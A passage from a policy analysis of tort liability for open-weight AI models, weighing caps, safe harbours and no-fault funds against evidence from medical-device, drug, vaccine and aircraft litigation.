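Volokh takes these concerns seriously but does not conclude that AI companies should be immune. Critics have raised the same objections to liability in many other industries, and American law has generally allowed the lawsuits anyway, on the theory that injured people should not pay for innovation and that liability encourages safer designs. Volokh also considers a narrower limit, which would block negligence claims for damage to reputation but allow them for damage to people or property, so the triage patient could still sue. The tort scholar John Goldberg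 was less pessimistic than Volokh even about libel, in comments Volokh published in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*.

Removing liability would also remove much of the reason to buy insurance. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a submission to a California working group, describes insurance as a complement to clear tort liability, not a replacement for it.

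### Caps on damages

Many American states cap punitive damages, which punish the defendant, and non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain. Suppose the patient has lost $400,000 in medical bills and earnings and would receive another $600,000 for pain and suffering without a cap. A $250,000 cap on non-economic damages would reduce the most he can receive from $1 million to $650,000. The amount the defendant saves depends on how much it could have paid.

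| Defendant's assets and insurance | Payment without cap | Payment with cap | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $800,000 | $800,000 | $650,000 | $150,000 |
| $5 million | $1,000,000 | $650,000 | $350,000 |

A liability cap saves the most money for the richest defendants and none for those who could not pay more than the cap anyway. A small deployer could still benefit from cheaper insurance, because the cap makes the insurer's largest possible payment lower and easier to predict.

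A cap on liability for each injury is less useful to an open-weight developer, since one flaw could injure people through thousands of deployments that the developer cannot count. A cap on total liability for each model would give the developer more certainty, but if claims exceeded the cap, victims would have to share a fixed amount or the last to sue would get nothing.

### Certification in exchange for a safe harbour

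*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and submit to yearly audits. In return, the developer would be protected from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models. Developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection, and it would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. If the commission revoked a lax body's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose its protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax bodies.

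Ball compares AI developers to phone and electricity companies. A phone company does not compensate the victims of a fraudster who uses its lines, but an electricity company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire. The triage assistant's mistake seems more like the faulty line, because the clinic was using the software for its intended purpose. So the safe harbour might not apply to the patient's claim, unless a court regarded dropping the nurse's check as misuse.

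Ball also argues that almost any developer liability would amount to strict liability for open-weight models, because a company can always apply stronger safeguards to a closed model. That would be true only if courts held that reasonable care requires keeping a model closed. Weil predicts nearly the opposite, that courts will not question the decision to release a model at all.

Certification would reduce this uncertainty, but open-weight developers might have trouble qualifying. Ball concedes that these developers often cannot monitor use or guarantee the other safeguards that certification is meant to encourage, and suggests that open models could have their own standards. A developer that later lost its certificate might owe damages for copies still in use.

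Small deployers would get no protection and could become the main targets of lawsuits. An injured third party might benefit if the standards prevented accidents, but would lose a solvent defendant when the person who misused the model had no money or couldn't be found. In one variation, the full safe harbour would cover only incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, the developer would have either no protection or a presumption of reasonable care that the claimant could disprove, so victims of smaller incidents would have weaker claims than victims of larger ones.

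Ball's February essays suggested a looser arrangement in which companies could earn a safe harbour by following best practices that they or a standards body had written. Cullen objected that juries can already treat compliance with industry standards as evidence of care but are free to disagree, and that companies with a financial interest should not make the final judgment. An Illinois bill backed by OpenAI, SB 3444, would require even less. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), it would protect developers from claims over catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. An open-weight developer could easily meet those conditions and still release an unsafe model.

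### No-fault compensation funds

A no-fault fund pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The usual model is the American programme for injuries from routine vaccines, which is financed by a tax on each dose. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the programme's spending reaches victims, compared with roughly 50% in tort cases, where much of the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

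An AI fund would probably be less efficient than the vaccine programme, which presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. AI has no equivalent list, so the triage patient would still need medical evidence that an earlier call would have prevented the damage to his heart.

Financing is also harder for open-weight models because nobody counts every use the way manufacturers count doses. Hosts do count tokens, so a levy of one cent per million tokens would raise about $400,000 a day from Fireworks, which processes 40 trillion tokens daily. But a clinic running Qwen on its own computers would pay nothing, even though its patients faced the same risk.

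If the fund replaced lawsuits, an open-weight developer could release models without open-ended liability, and a small deployer would pay a predictable charge. Third parties would no longer depend on the deployer's solvency, but they might receive less than their full losses. The vaccine programme, for example, limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000. A flat levy would charge a clinic the same whether or not it employs a nurse to check messages, so the fund would need to charge careless deployers more to preserve the incentive to check.

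### Ball's later position

Ball became more favourable to tort law during 2025. *For All Issues So Triable*, published that August, discusses a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Ball called the case an example of the tort system working as designed, but still worried that unchecked litigation could crush the American AI industry. Ball also asked what would happen if the same thing occurred with an open model on someone's own computer, where the developer could not monitor the conversation.

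By the autumn, Ball wrote in *Be It Enacted* that he expected existing judge-made law to serve AI well for at least a few years. *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026), in the free-market Manhattan Institute's City Journal, also argues that the traditional tort system is well equipped to handle the problems AI raises.

Ball's draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require courts to consider how a developer had distributed a model, including whether it had released the weights, and who had "material control" when the harm occurred. Material control means both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in that setting. In the triage case, the health-software firm would probably have it, and Alibaba probably would not if it had only posted the weights. But the draft creates no presumption either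 way, so a court could still hold Alibaba liable for a defect in the original model.

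## Does liability on users reduce demand for a new technology?

Research on American medicine suggests that liability leads doctors and hospitals to want more of the technology that lowers their risk of losing a lawsuit and less of the technology that raises it. They are the closest test case for deployers because they choose devices, drugs and software that other companies made, use them on patients who know little about them, and are the easiest people to sue when something goes wrong. The measurements below come from devices, drugs and hospital records, so they apply to open-weight models only by analogy.

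### How liability can increase demand

Several legal scholars have argued that malpractice suits discourage doctors from trying new treatments, because courts compare what a doctor did with what doctors usually do. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, describe a model in which such suits can have this effect but can also encourage doctors to try new treatments.

In the model, a doctor chooses between a standard technology, *O*, and a new one, *N*. Each has a benefit to the patient, *b*, and a probability of a bad outcome, *r*. A bad outcome has an expected cost to the doctor of *H*. Insurance usually covers the damages, so much of this cost is lost time, stress and harm to the doctor's reputation. The value of a technology to the doctor is *b* − *rH*, and the doctor adopts the new one if

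*b*ₙ ≥ *b*ₒ − *H*(*r*ₒ − *r*ₙ).

A doctor will therefore accept a somewhat less effective device if it is safer, and will want a larger benefit from a riskier one. A law that limits damages lowers *H* and weakens both effects. This can reverse the doctor's choice, as the invented figures below show, with risks set unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Device | Benefit | Risk of a bad outcome | Value to the doctor if *H* is 50 | Value to the doctor if *H* is 10 |
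|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 | 60% | 30 | 54 |
| New and safer | 55 | 20% | 45 | 53 |
| New and riskier | 70 | 90% | 25 | 61 |

When a bad outcome costs the doctor 50, the doctor would pay up to 15 for the safer device and nothing for the riskier one. When it costs 10, the doctor would pay nothing for the safer device and up to 7 for the riskier one. Inventors invest in the devices doctors will pay for, so limiting liability discourages safer devices and encourages riskier ones.

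The total effect of limiting liability depends on how dangerous the standard technology is. If it is riskier than most new ideas, doctors adopt many new devices partly to avoid lawsuits, so limiting liability reduces both adoption and invention. If the standard technology is already fairly safe, limiting liability increases adoption and could increase or reduce invention.

### Damage caps and medical-device patents

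In a 2016 working paper, Galasso and Luo tested the model on state laws that cap non-economic damages. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced or removed a cap, and some did both. Galasso and Luo compared medical-device patents by inventors in those states with patents elsewhere, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. Patenting was about 14% lower when a cap was in force, or about four fewer patents a year for a typical state with 28.

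Lower liability for users of medical devices was associated with less innovation in devices. Galasso and Luo argue that this happened because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits were less willing to pay for equipment that would help them avoid being sued, such as monitors or tools for difficult deliveries.

The pattern across specialties supports this. Patents fell by about 17% in surgery and orthopaedics, where roughly 20% of doctors face a malpractice claim each year, but did not change significantly in dentistry or optics, where fewer than 3% do.

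The effect also varied with the quality of the invention, which Galasso and Luo measured by how often later patents cited it. The number of patents in the middle of the range fell by an estimated 33% to 56%, while the most and least cited fifths showed no clear change. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with an overall fall of 14%, so the pattern is more believable than the sizes. The pattern fits the model, in which doctors ignore poor inventions regardless of the law, while for the best inventions the gain to risky devices offsets the loss to safe ones.

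The main result barely changed when Galasso and Luo left out the five states with the most device patents, the ten companies with the most, or the three states whose caps applied only to malpractice. A statistical method designed for counts gave a smaller fall, of about 9%. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that states with caps were becoming less inventive in general.

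Galasso and Luo also compared individual states with a weighted mix of states that never had a cap, chosen to match each state's earlier patenting. The six most inventive states that adopted a cap and kept it had between 22 and 52 fewer device patents a year than the mix, and most of the gap opened after five or six years. In Texas and Ohio, which dropped their caps, patenting rose by 48 and 63 patents a year. The ten less inventive states that adopted caps showed little change.

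Caps in other states had no clear effect, except perhaps within 500 kilometres. This fits the demand explanation less well, because device makers sell across the country, so a cap in Ohio should also reduce demand for devices invented in Indiana. Galasso and Luo point out that many devices are invented by the doctors who use them. Between 1990 and 1996, about 19% of device patents listed a physician as an inventor. Patents listing a physician fell by about 35% under a cap, while the fall in other patents was not statistically significant. Some of the effect may therefore come from doctors losing interest in solving a problem, rather than from a loss of customers.

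Patents measure innovation, but they are only an indirect measure of use. Patent data would not show a hospital buying twice as many of an old device, and many patented devices never reach a hospital. Galasso and Luo cite one study of use, by Avraham and Schanzenbach, which looked at heart-attack patients. After states introduced caps, the share who had an angioplasty, in which a doctor widens an artery with a small balloon, fell by about two percentage points. The share who had bypass surgery, which is more invasive, rose by about half a point. So liability appears to have increased the use of angioplasty and reduced the use of bypass surgery.

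### After the CT-scanner accidents

A CT scanner combines many X-rays into a detailed image, and sharper images have traditionally required more radiation. In October 2009, the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans. The hospital had changed a scanner's settings to show blood flow more clearly. Investigators later found about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals.

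American regulators found that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had broken no rules. Courts also cleared them of liability because the hospitals had misconfigured the machines, according to *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a Brookings article by the same two economists. The case resembles one in which a clinic badly reconfigures a sound AI model.

The manufacturers improved their scanners anyway. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents for radiation safety with patents for other features of the same kinds of equipment, before and after 2010. Safety patents rose by about 110% relative to the others. Companies may have moved money away from other features, which would exaggerate the increase. Comparisons with other medical devices gave estimates from 36% to 87%.

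Some of the new features were simple, such as a warning when a dose exceeded a set limit. Others used a different technique to build the images, which could cut radiation by up to 90%. Engineers had known of this technique since the 1970s but had set it aside because it needed too much computing power. After the accidents, it was still slower than the standard method, and radiologists took about 90 days to get used to the new images. Hospitals accepted these drawbacks once safety mattered more to them.

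Hospitals' use of scanners and their spending on them moved in opposite directions. High-radiation scans of Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, fell by about 20% relative to other kinds of imaging. Over the same period, hospitals and clinics became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. The apparent effect of fear on demand therefore depends on whether one counts scans or upgrades.

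The accidents did not change any liability rule, so this is evidence about fear of harm in general. Doctors and hospital managers may have worried about lawsuits, but also about their patients, their reputations and the more than 20 articles that the *New York Times* published on medical radiation. A new liability rule for AI would probably have a weaker effect if it attracted less attention.

### Electronic records as evidence

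The clearest evidence that legal risk can put users off a technology comes from hospital software. *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) studies electronic medical records, which replace patients' paper files. These systems can prevent mistakes such as a misread dose, but they also record who opened or changed a file and when, which a patient's lawyer can use. In one case, a patient left paralysed by surgery at first blamed the surgeon, but the focus of the lawsuit changed after the electronic record cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been in the room throughout.

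Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Thirteen US states introduced rules on electronic discovery between 1996 and 2007. Most of these rules made it easier to obtain electronic data, which lawyers had often agreed to leave out of discovery. Miller and Tucker followed US hospitals from 1994 to 2007. In an average year, 3.3% of the hospitals without electronic records signed a contract for them. A discovery rule reduced that share by 1.1 percentage points, or about a third.

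Several checks suggest that the rules caused the drop. Hospitals also became less likely to adopt systems for entering doctors' orders, which create similar evidence, but no less likely to adopt financial software, which isn't part of a medical record. The drop was larger in states with high malpractice payments for the kinds of mistake that electronic records can reveal or prevent. The rules seem to have come mainly from disputes in the financial industry, so states were probably not reacting to their hospitals. However, the measured effect includes any effect of the publicity and legal training that came with each new rule.

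Small hospitals responded most. Miller and Tucker suggest this is because small hospitals lack the lawyers and technical staff to prepare electronic records for a lawsuit. Industry specialists told the researchers that computer experts add about 50% to the cost of assembling a defence team. The data leave out many of the smallest hospitals, so the average effect across all hospitals may have been larger.

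Caps on damages, by contrast, had no significant effect on whether hospitals adopted electronic records, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Adoption depended instead on whether the technology would produce evidence against the hospital. This is compatible with the patent results, because a hospital that fears lawsuits may want a safer surgical device but avoid a record system. Electronic records can also make patients safer, so the fear of creating evidence can deter a technology that would have prevented injuries.

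AI systems raise the same problem because they can record every request and answer. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, a theoretical paper about AI that acts as a doctor, Chan (2026) argues that making the AI's side pay for the AI's mistakes gives the right incentives if the record can separate those mistakes from the patient's failure to follow advice and from the natural course of the disease. Otherwise, there may be no liability rule that fully does so. Chan also warns of "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers design the record with future lawsuits in mind.

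The deployer of an open-weight model can also decide what to record. A clinic that runs Qwen on its own computers might record very little if it fears lawsuits. Some hospitals similarly bought software that limited what counted as the legal medical record. But a clinic with no records would struggle to prove that a nurse had checked a message. The EU's new rules on disclosure and record-keeping should also make it harder to escape liability by recording little, though they could deter a small clinic from using AI at all.

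### When drug companies share the liability

Drugs provide better evidence about use, because researchers can count prescriptions. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) studied private insurance claims for 1,227 drugs from 1997 to 2007. It found that higher malpractice liability for doctors reduced prescriptions by 15% to 19% in states that cap punitive damages against drug companies, where doctors can expect to bear more of the cost themselves. This is the most direct evidence here that liability makes professionals use a risky product less.

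Holding drug companies liable can have the opposite effect by reducing what doctors pay in malpractice cases. A drug company in the United States is mainly liable for failing to warn doctors about side effects, so the patient's lawyer wants the doctor to testify that the warning was inadequate. In exchange, the lawyer may drop the claim against the doctor or settle it for less. The testimony is worth more to the lawyer when the company could owe large punitive damages. Helland and colleagues found that when states capped punitive damages, doctors' payments in cases about medication errors rose by 13% to 14%, while their payments in other malpractice cases did not change significantly.

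Doctors seem to respond to this protection. Among states without a cap on doctors' non-economic damages, those that exposed drug companies to higher liability had 7.4% more prescriptions per visit than the others, while among states with a cap they had 5.2% fewer. After adjusting these raw figures for other differences, Helland and colleagues still found that company liability increased prescribing where doctors' own liability was high, but found no significant effect where it was low.

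This happens because a drug company sells in every state and has little reason to change its warnings when one state changes its law, while a doctor in that state notices the change immediately. The state wanted to make the company more careful, but instead it made doctors less cautious. More prescriptions aren't necessarily bad for patients, since doctors who fear lawsuits may prescribe too little. The study does not measure patients' health.

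An open-weight developer would have even less reason to respond to one state's law. If Ohio made developers share liability, Alibaba would probably not retrain Qwen, but clinics in Ohio might check its output less. Any drop in checking should be largest for models from solvent American developers, since lawyers could collect money from them. A federal or EU-wide rule would cover a larger share of a developer's business and give it more reason to improve the model.

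### What a liable clinic might do with an open-weight model

The medical evidence suggests that a liable clinic would compare an AI model with whatever it uses now, and would consider safeguards as well as the model. Suppose having staff sort patients' messages leads to six serious injuries per 100,000 messages. Using an open-weight assistant instead saves $30 a message but raises the number of injuries to ten. Safeguards, such as testing the model on the clinic's own patients and running a second program that looks for signs of a heart attack, cost $25 a message and reduce the number to two.

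| Choice | Saving per message | Injuries per 100,000 messages | Saving minus damages, if each injury costs the clinic $1 million | Saving minus damages, if each injury costs the clinic $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff sort messages | $0 | 6 | −$60 | −$6 |
| Assistant alone | $30 | 10 | −$70 | $20 |
| Assistant with safeguards | $5 | 2 | −$15 | $3 |

A clinic that pays the full $1 million uses the assistant with safeguards. A clinic that pays only $100,000, because of a cap or because it has no more money, uses the assistant without them. Both use the open-weight model, so a count of adopters would not show the effect of liability, even though the clinic without safeguards injures five times as many patients.

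In this example, the fully liable clinic would keep using AI only if the safeguards brought injuries below 6.5 per 100,000. Otherwise, it would go back to having staff sort the messages. Liability would therefore reduce use most where the AI is riskier than current practice and nobody knows how to fix it cheaply. It could increase use where AI is already safer than the staff it replaces.

Uncertainty about liability could also reduce demand. Galasso and Luo write in a Brookings article that liability is more likely to suppress innovation when damages are exceptionally high, when safer technology is unavailable or too expensive, and when court decisions are hard to predict. Court decisions about AI are hard to predict today. A clinic that doesn't know whether a court will consider its safeguards reasonable may decide not to buy them or use the model. Clear standards for testing and record-keeping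 could help persuade it to use the model, even if the damages it might owe stayed the same.

With open weights, the health-software firm can take precautions such as adding a warning, retraining the model on cases it got wrong, or testing an unchanging version for as long as it likes. Physicians who invented their own devices were in a similar position, and their patenting fell most clearly when caps reduced their liability. If the analogy holds, liability could encourage software firms to develop safeguards for the models they use. But a firm that finds this too expensive could switch to a closed model whose provider offers an indemnity.

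The analogy with medical devices is weakest on who gets paid for safety. Device makers can charge hospitals more for a safer scanner, which is why hospitals' fear of liability led to new patents. With open weights, the extra money would go to firms that sell testing, monitoring and hosting, which may not include the developer. Liability for deployers could therefore improve the safeguards around open-weight models without improving the models themselves much. Medical devices also have to satisfy a regulator before hospitals can buy them, so doctors choose from a safer range of products than people who download models from Hugging Face.

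Patents would measure these effects poorly for open-weight models, since developers often publish their improvements instead of patenting them. Spending on safeguards and hosts' traffic in medicine and other high-risk fields would be more informative. The EU's new product liability rules may offer a chance to collect such data. If some countries miss the 9 December 2026 deadline, researchers could compare software firms there with firms in countries that applied the rules on time, as Miller and Tucker compared hospitals in different states. The comparison would be imperfect, because software firms sell across borders and may prepare for the new rules early.

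## Does liability drive suppliers out of the market?

Liability can drive a supplier out of a market even if it keeps winning in court. In the early 1990s, the chemical company DuPont stopped selling plastics to makers of permanent medical implants after patients sued it over another company's jaw implant. American makers of other implants then patented fewer inventions. By contrast, companies sued over their own medical devices delayed new products but seldom gave up on them.

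An open-weight developer has more in common with DuPont than with a device maker, because it supplies a general-purpose input to customers it may know nothing about. But it gives that input away and cannot take it back, so evidence from other industries is only a rough guide to how it would respond to liability.

### DuPont and the jaw implants

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of implants that replaced the jaw joint. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its implant in 1983, and surgeons across the country soon adopted it. Several years later, they began to find that the implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons not to implant any more, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy.

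Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts 651 lawsuits by 1,605 patients and spouses in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from jaw implants, each of which contained about five cents' worth of its plastic.

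To protect itself, DuPont had told implant makers since the 1950s that its materials were not made for medical use and that the makers had to rely on their own medical judgment. American courts also generally protect companies that supply sound raw materials. The warnings and the case law may have helped DuPont win, but they did not stop patients from suing.

In January 1993, DuPont wrote to customers that it would phase out sales of material for permanent implants within about a year, because of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers. It would still supply material for some temporary implants, but only under contracts with special terms on risk. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, when silicone breast implants were attracting lawsuits. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling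 to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded an indemnity and proof that the customer could pay it.

The same materials went into pacemakers, heart valves and stitches, so the withdrawal also affected companies that had no connection to jaw implants. Some of these companies told a Senate hearing in 1994 that they were stockpiling plastic and spending money on finding new suppliers instead of on developing products. Because they wanted Congress to protect their suppliers, they had a reason to emphasise the damage, but nobody disputes that DuPont and Dow left.

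### Why DuPont did not just raise its price

Galasso and Luo explain DuPont's decision with a simple model. A supplier sells the same material to a small, risky market, A, and to a much larger, safe market, B. The model assumes that the material costs nothing to make. At a price of *p*, a share 1 − *p* of the potential customers in A buy it. Each sale in A also brings an expected legal cost, *l*, which includes damages, lawyers' fees and managers' time.

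The supplier's profit in A is (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*). This is highest when the price is (1 + *l*)/2, which leaves a profit of (1 − *l*)²/4.

| Expected legal cost per sale | Best price | Share of potential customers who buy | Supplier's profit in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 1 or more | None | 0% | 0 |

As the legal cost rises, the supplier passes some of it on to its customers, so fewer of them can afford to develop products. Once the legal cost reaches 1, no customer will pay enough to cover it, and the supplier leaves the market.

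The supplier loses very little by leaving A if B is large. By one estimate, the implant market for polymers (the plastics in question) was 0.005% of the revenue from other industries, which would make B about 20,000 times as large as A. The supplier in the model would then earn 5,000 from B and at most 0.25 from A. If it leaves A, it still has almost as much reason to invent better plastics, but its customers in A may lose a material they cannot replace.

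Implant makers could have kept DuPont as a supplier by promising to cover its legal costs. Galasso and Luo suggest two reasons this seldom happened. DuPont would have had to negotiate with many customers for very small sales, and after Vitek's collapse nobody could agree how large the risk was. An indemnity from a company like Vitek would also have been worthless by the time DuPont needed it.

### The effect on new implants

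To measure the damage, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. Their difference-in-differences study compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. They sorted the patents into about 2,700 narrow categories and treated a category as affected if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers had separate legal problems.

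The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, the average implant category produced about one patent a year, 36% fewer than the roughly 1.5 it would have produced if it had kept pace with other devices. The gap widened each year as more suppliers left, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

The 36% comes from the 2019 working paper. In the abstract of the published version, Galasso and Luo (2022) again call the effect large but give no figure. The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Two statistical models designed for counts, used as checks in the working paper, imply falls of about 15% and 27%. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, by roughly half relative to similar devices, though this estimate is less precise.

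Patenting might have fallen for other reasons, such as patients becoming afraid of implants or implant makers worrying about lawsuits against themselves. But Galasso and Luo found no significant drop in the number of implant operations compared with other procedures.

Galasso and Luo also compared American implant makers with foreign ones. Both sold to American patients and faced American liability law, but the foreign firms could more easily buy plastic from suppliers that had few assets in the United States. Patenting fell much more among American firms than among foreign ones. Part of this gap arises because American firms had more patents to begin with, but Galasso and Luo report that the result also holds in a version of the analysis that reduces this problem. The number of patents that non-American applicants obtained in Britain, France and Germany did not fall significantly. The loss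 of suppliers therefore seems to have been an important cause of the fall in patenting, though perhaps not the only one.

As the model predicts, patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont. This suggests that a similar change in AI could go unnoticed, because a developer that feared liability might train AI models just as good as before but stop publishing the weights.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. They call this figure illustrative, and it does not fully account for the injuries some of those devices would have caused. Vitek's implant also once seemed promising, so the study does not establish whether the public lost or gained overall.

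### The 1998 exemption

Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. In the Act's findings, Congress noted that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable, but suppliers had stopped selling anyway, partly because of the cost of litigation.

Under the Act, a company that supplies raw materials or components is not liable for harm from an implant unless it also made or sold the implant, or supplied material that caused the harm by failing to meet the contract or specifications. A supplier can ask the court early on to dismiss it from the case, and until the court decides, the patient's lawyers can demand very little evidence from it. The patient must normally sue the manufacturer as well. These procedures address DuPont's actual problem, the expense of defending lawsuits that it won. The Act does not cover claims over silicone gel in breast implants, and Congress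 said that it was not meant to protect negligent suppliers.

Patenting by American implant makers began to recover soon after the Act, and within four or five years it had returned to its old level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo are cautious about crediting the Act, because implant makers had also found other materials and offered their suppliers stronger indemnities and more insurance. Patenting did not rise above its old level afterwards, so the inventions missing from the earlier years were probably lost rather than postponed.

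A similar law for AI would protect Alibaba if it only posted Qwen's weights, but not if it also sold the triage assistant. Alibaba could still be liable if Qwen did not match its published specifications. A court might treat a model card's accuracy claims as specifications, which would give developers a reason to claim less.

Copying the law would also leave a gap in safety. Congress could exempt the suppliers of implant materials partly because implant makers already had to show the FDA that their devices were safe. Some medical AI has to pass a similar review, but most products built on open-weight models do not.

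### When patients sue the manufacturer

DuPont could abandon implants because they were a tiny part of its business, but a company whose main business is medical devices cannot leave so easily. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024; journal version 2026) follows 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and measures new products by applications to the FDA. During that time, 16 of the companies faced large groups of lawsuits over their own products, totaling 215,483 individual cases.

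In years without active lawsuits, a company had about a 37% chance of applying to sell at least one new product in a category that attracted litigation. During the lawsuits, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. When Galasso and Luo allowed for separate trends in very narrow areas of technology, the estimated drop was about half as large.

The slowdown was mostly limited to the type of device involved in the lawsuits. Rivals selling that type also introduced fewer new products, but their decline was about half as large. The companies that patients had sued introduced as many products as before in their other categories, and they did not cut back on patenting. New product introductions in the affected category recovered by about the second year after the lawsuits ended. Patients can still face a long wait, since the lawsuits lasted about seven years on average.

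Companies may have been waiting for the lawsuits to end. Lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the other side may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. This would explain why the number of new products fell soon after the lawsuits began and stayed low until the lawsuits ended, however long that took.

The lawsuits may also have made devices safer. A smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during or after litigation involved injury or death. Companies also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. However, Galasso and Luo could not calculate the rate of injuries because they lacked data on how often doctors used each device.

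If open-weight developers behaved like these companies, a wave of lawsuits over Qwen's medical mistakes would delay new releases but not end them. The delay could affect many more users, however, because a developer that postpones a general-purpose model postpones it for programmers, translators and everyone else, while a device company that postpones a new hip implant can still introduce a pacemaker. A developer might also hesitate to publish a safer version if courts could treat it as an admission that the old one was unsafe, even though thousands of deployers would still be running the old version.

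The amount of liability matters as well. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At low to moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation, probably because companies were trying to make their products safer. At very high levels, the effect was negative. At the average level, liability costs raised research and development spending, relative to company size, by 15%. The study compared companies at one time, so the results may partly reflect other differences between them.

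DuPont was far above the average, with legal costs thousands of times what it had earned from jaw implants. An open-weight developer could easily be in a similar position with a particular group of users, because it may earn nothing from them.

### Vaccines and small aircraft

In the American vaccine and small-aircraft industries, manufacturers also left the market, blamed liability and then obtained protection from Congress. The evidence is weaker than for implants, because it consists mostly of what happened before and after a change in the law.

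According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed only nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981 against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but were filing more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the vaccine ran short.

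In 1986, Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers and set up the no-fault compensation programme. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which linked this law and two other government policies to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies increased demand by recommending a vaccine for all infants and paying for older people's flu shots, so the 2.5-fold figure does not measure the effect of liability alone.

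An earlier case more closely resembles a developer's decision about whether to release a model. In 1976, the American government wanted to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. The companies would not supply the vaccine until Congress agreed that the government would take responsibility for legal claims over it. They had unusual bargaining power because the government urgently needed the vaccine and had few other sources. A developer that threatened to withhold an open-weight model would have less power, since a dozen other developers might release something nearly as good.

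American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making its piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production, as it had promised to do if the law passed. Shipments rose to almost 3,000 in 2000, about a sixth of the 1978 figure. Liability clearly mattered to Cessna, but the industry also faced competition from a huge stock of used planes and had lost a tax break for business purchases in 1986.

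The 1994 aircraft law is relevant to open weights because planes, like weights, stay in use long after their makers have turned to newer products. With a time limit, a developer would at least know when its liability for an old model would end. The limit would have to be much shorter than the aircraft law's 18 years to affect release decisions, but a short limit could leave people without a claim against the developer while deployers were still using the model. The aircraft law reduces this problem by exempting claims for people who were not on board, such as someone in a house that a plane hit. It also gives each new part its own 18-year period. A similar rule for AI could start a new period for a fine-tuned version, but only for the company that did the fine-tuning.

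### How far an open-weight developer resembles DuPont

Like DuPont, an open-weight developer makes a general-purpose input, earns little or nothing from most uses of it, and may be much richer than the companies that build on it. It also has fewer ways to protect itself. DuPont could stop selling to implant makers and keep selling to car makers, but a developer that posts weights for anyone to download cannot withhold them only from clinics.

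Suppose 1,000 firms would use a model, and the developer would earn $1,000 a year from each through hosting or other business. The developer's expected liability is $100 for each of 990 firms and $150,000 for each of the other ten, which are clinics.

| Developer's choice | Income | Expected liability | Income minus liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights to everyone | $1,000,000 | $1,599,000 | −$599,000 |
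| Release under a licence that bans medical use, which two clinics ignore | $990,000 | $399,000 | $591,000 |
| Keep the model closed and refuse clinics | $990,000 | $99,000 | $891,000 |

A closed provider can refuse to serve the clinics and keep nearly all its income. The open-weight developer would lose money because of 1% of its users, so it might withhold the weights from everyone. A licence that bans medical use helps only as far as clinics obey it or courts excuse the developer when they don't. In this example, liability in one field could end open release in every field, which is worse than what happened with DuPont's plastics.

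If only deployers are liable, the developer expects to pay nothing, and the most it can lose is the $10,000 that the ten clinics would have brought in. Deployer liability should therefore affect release decisions much less than developer liability would.

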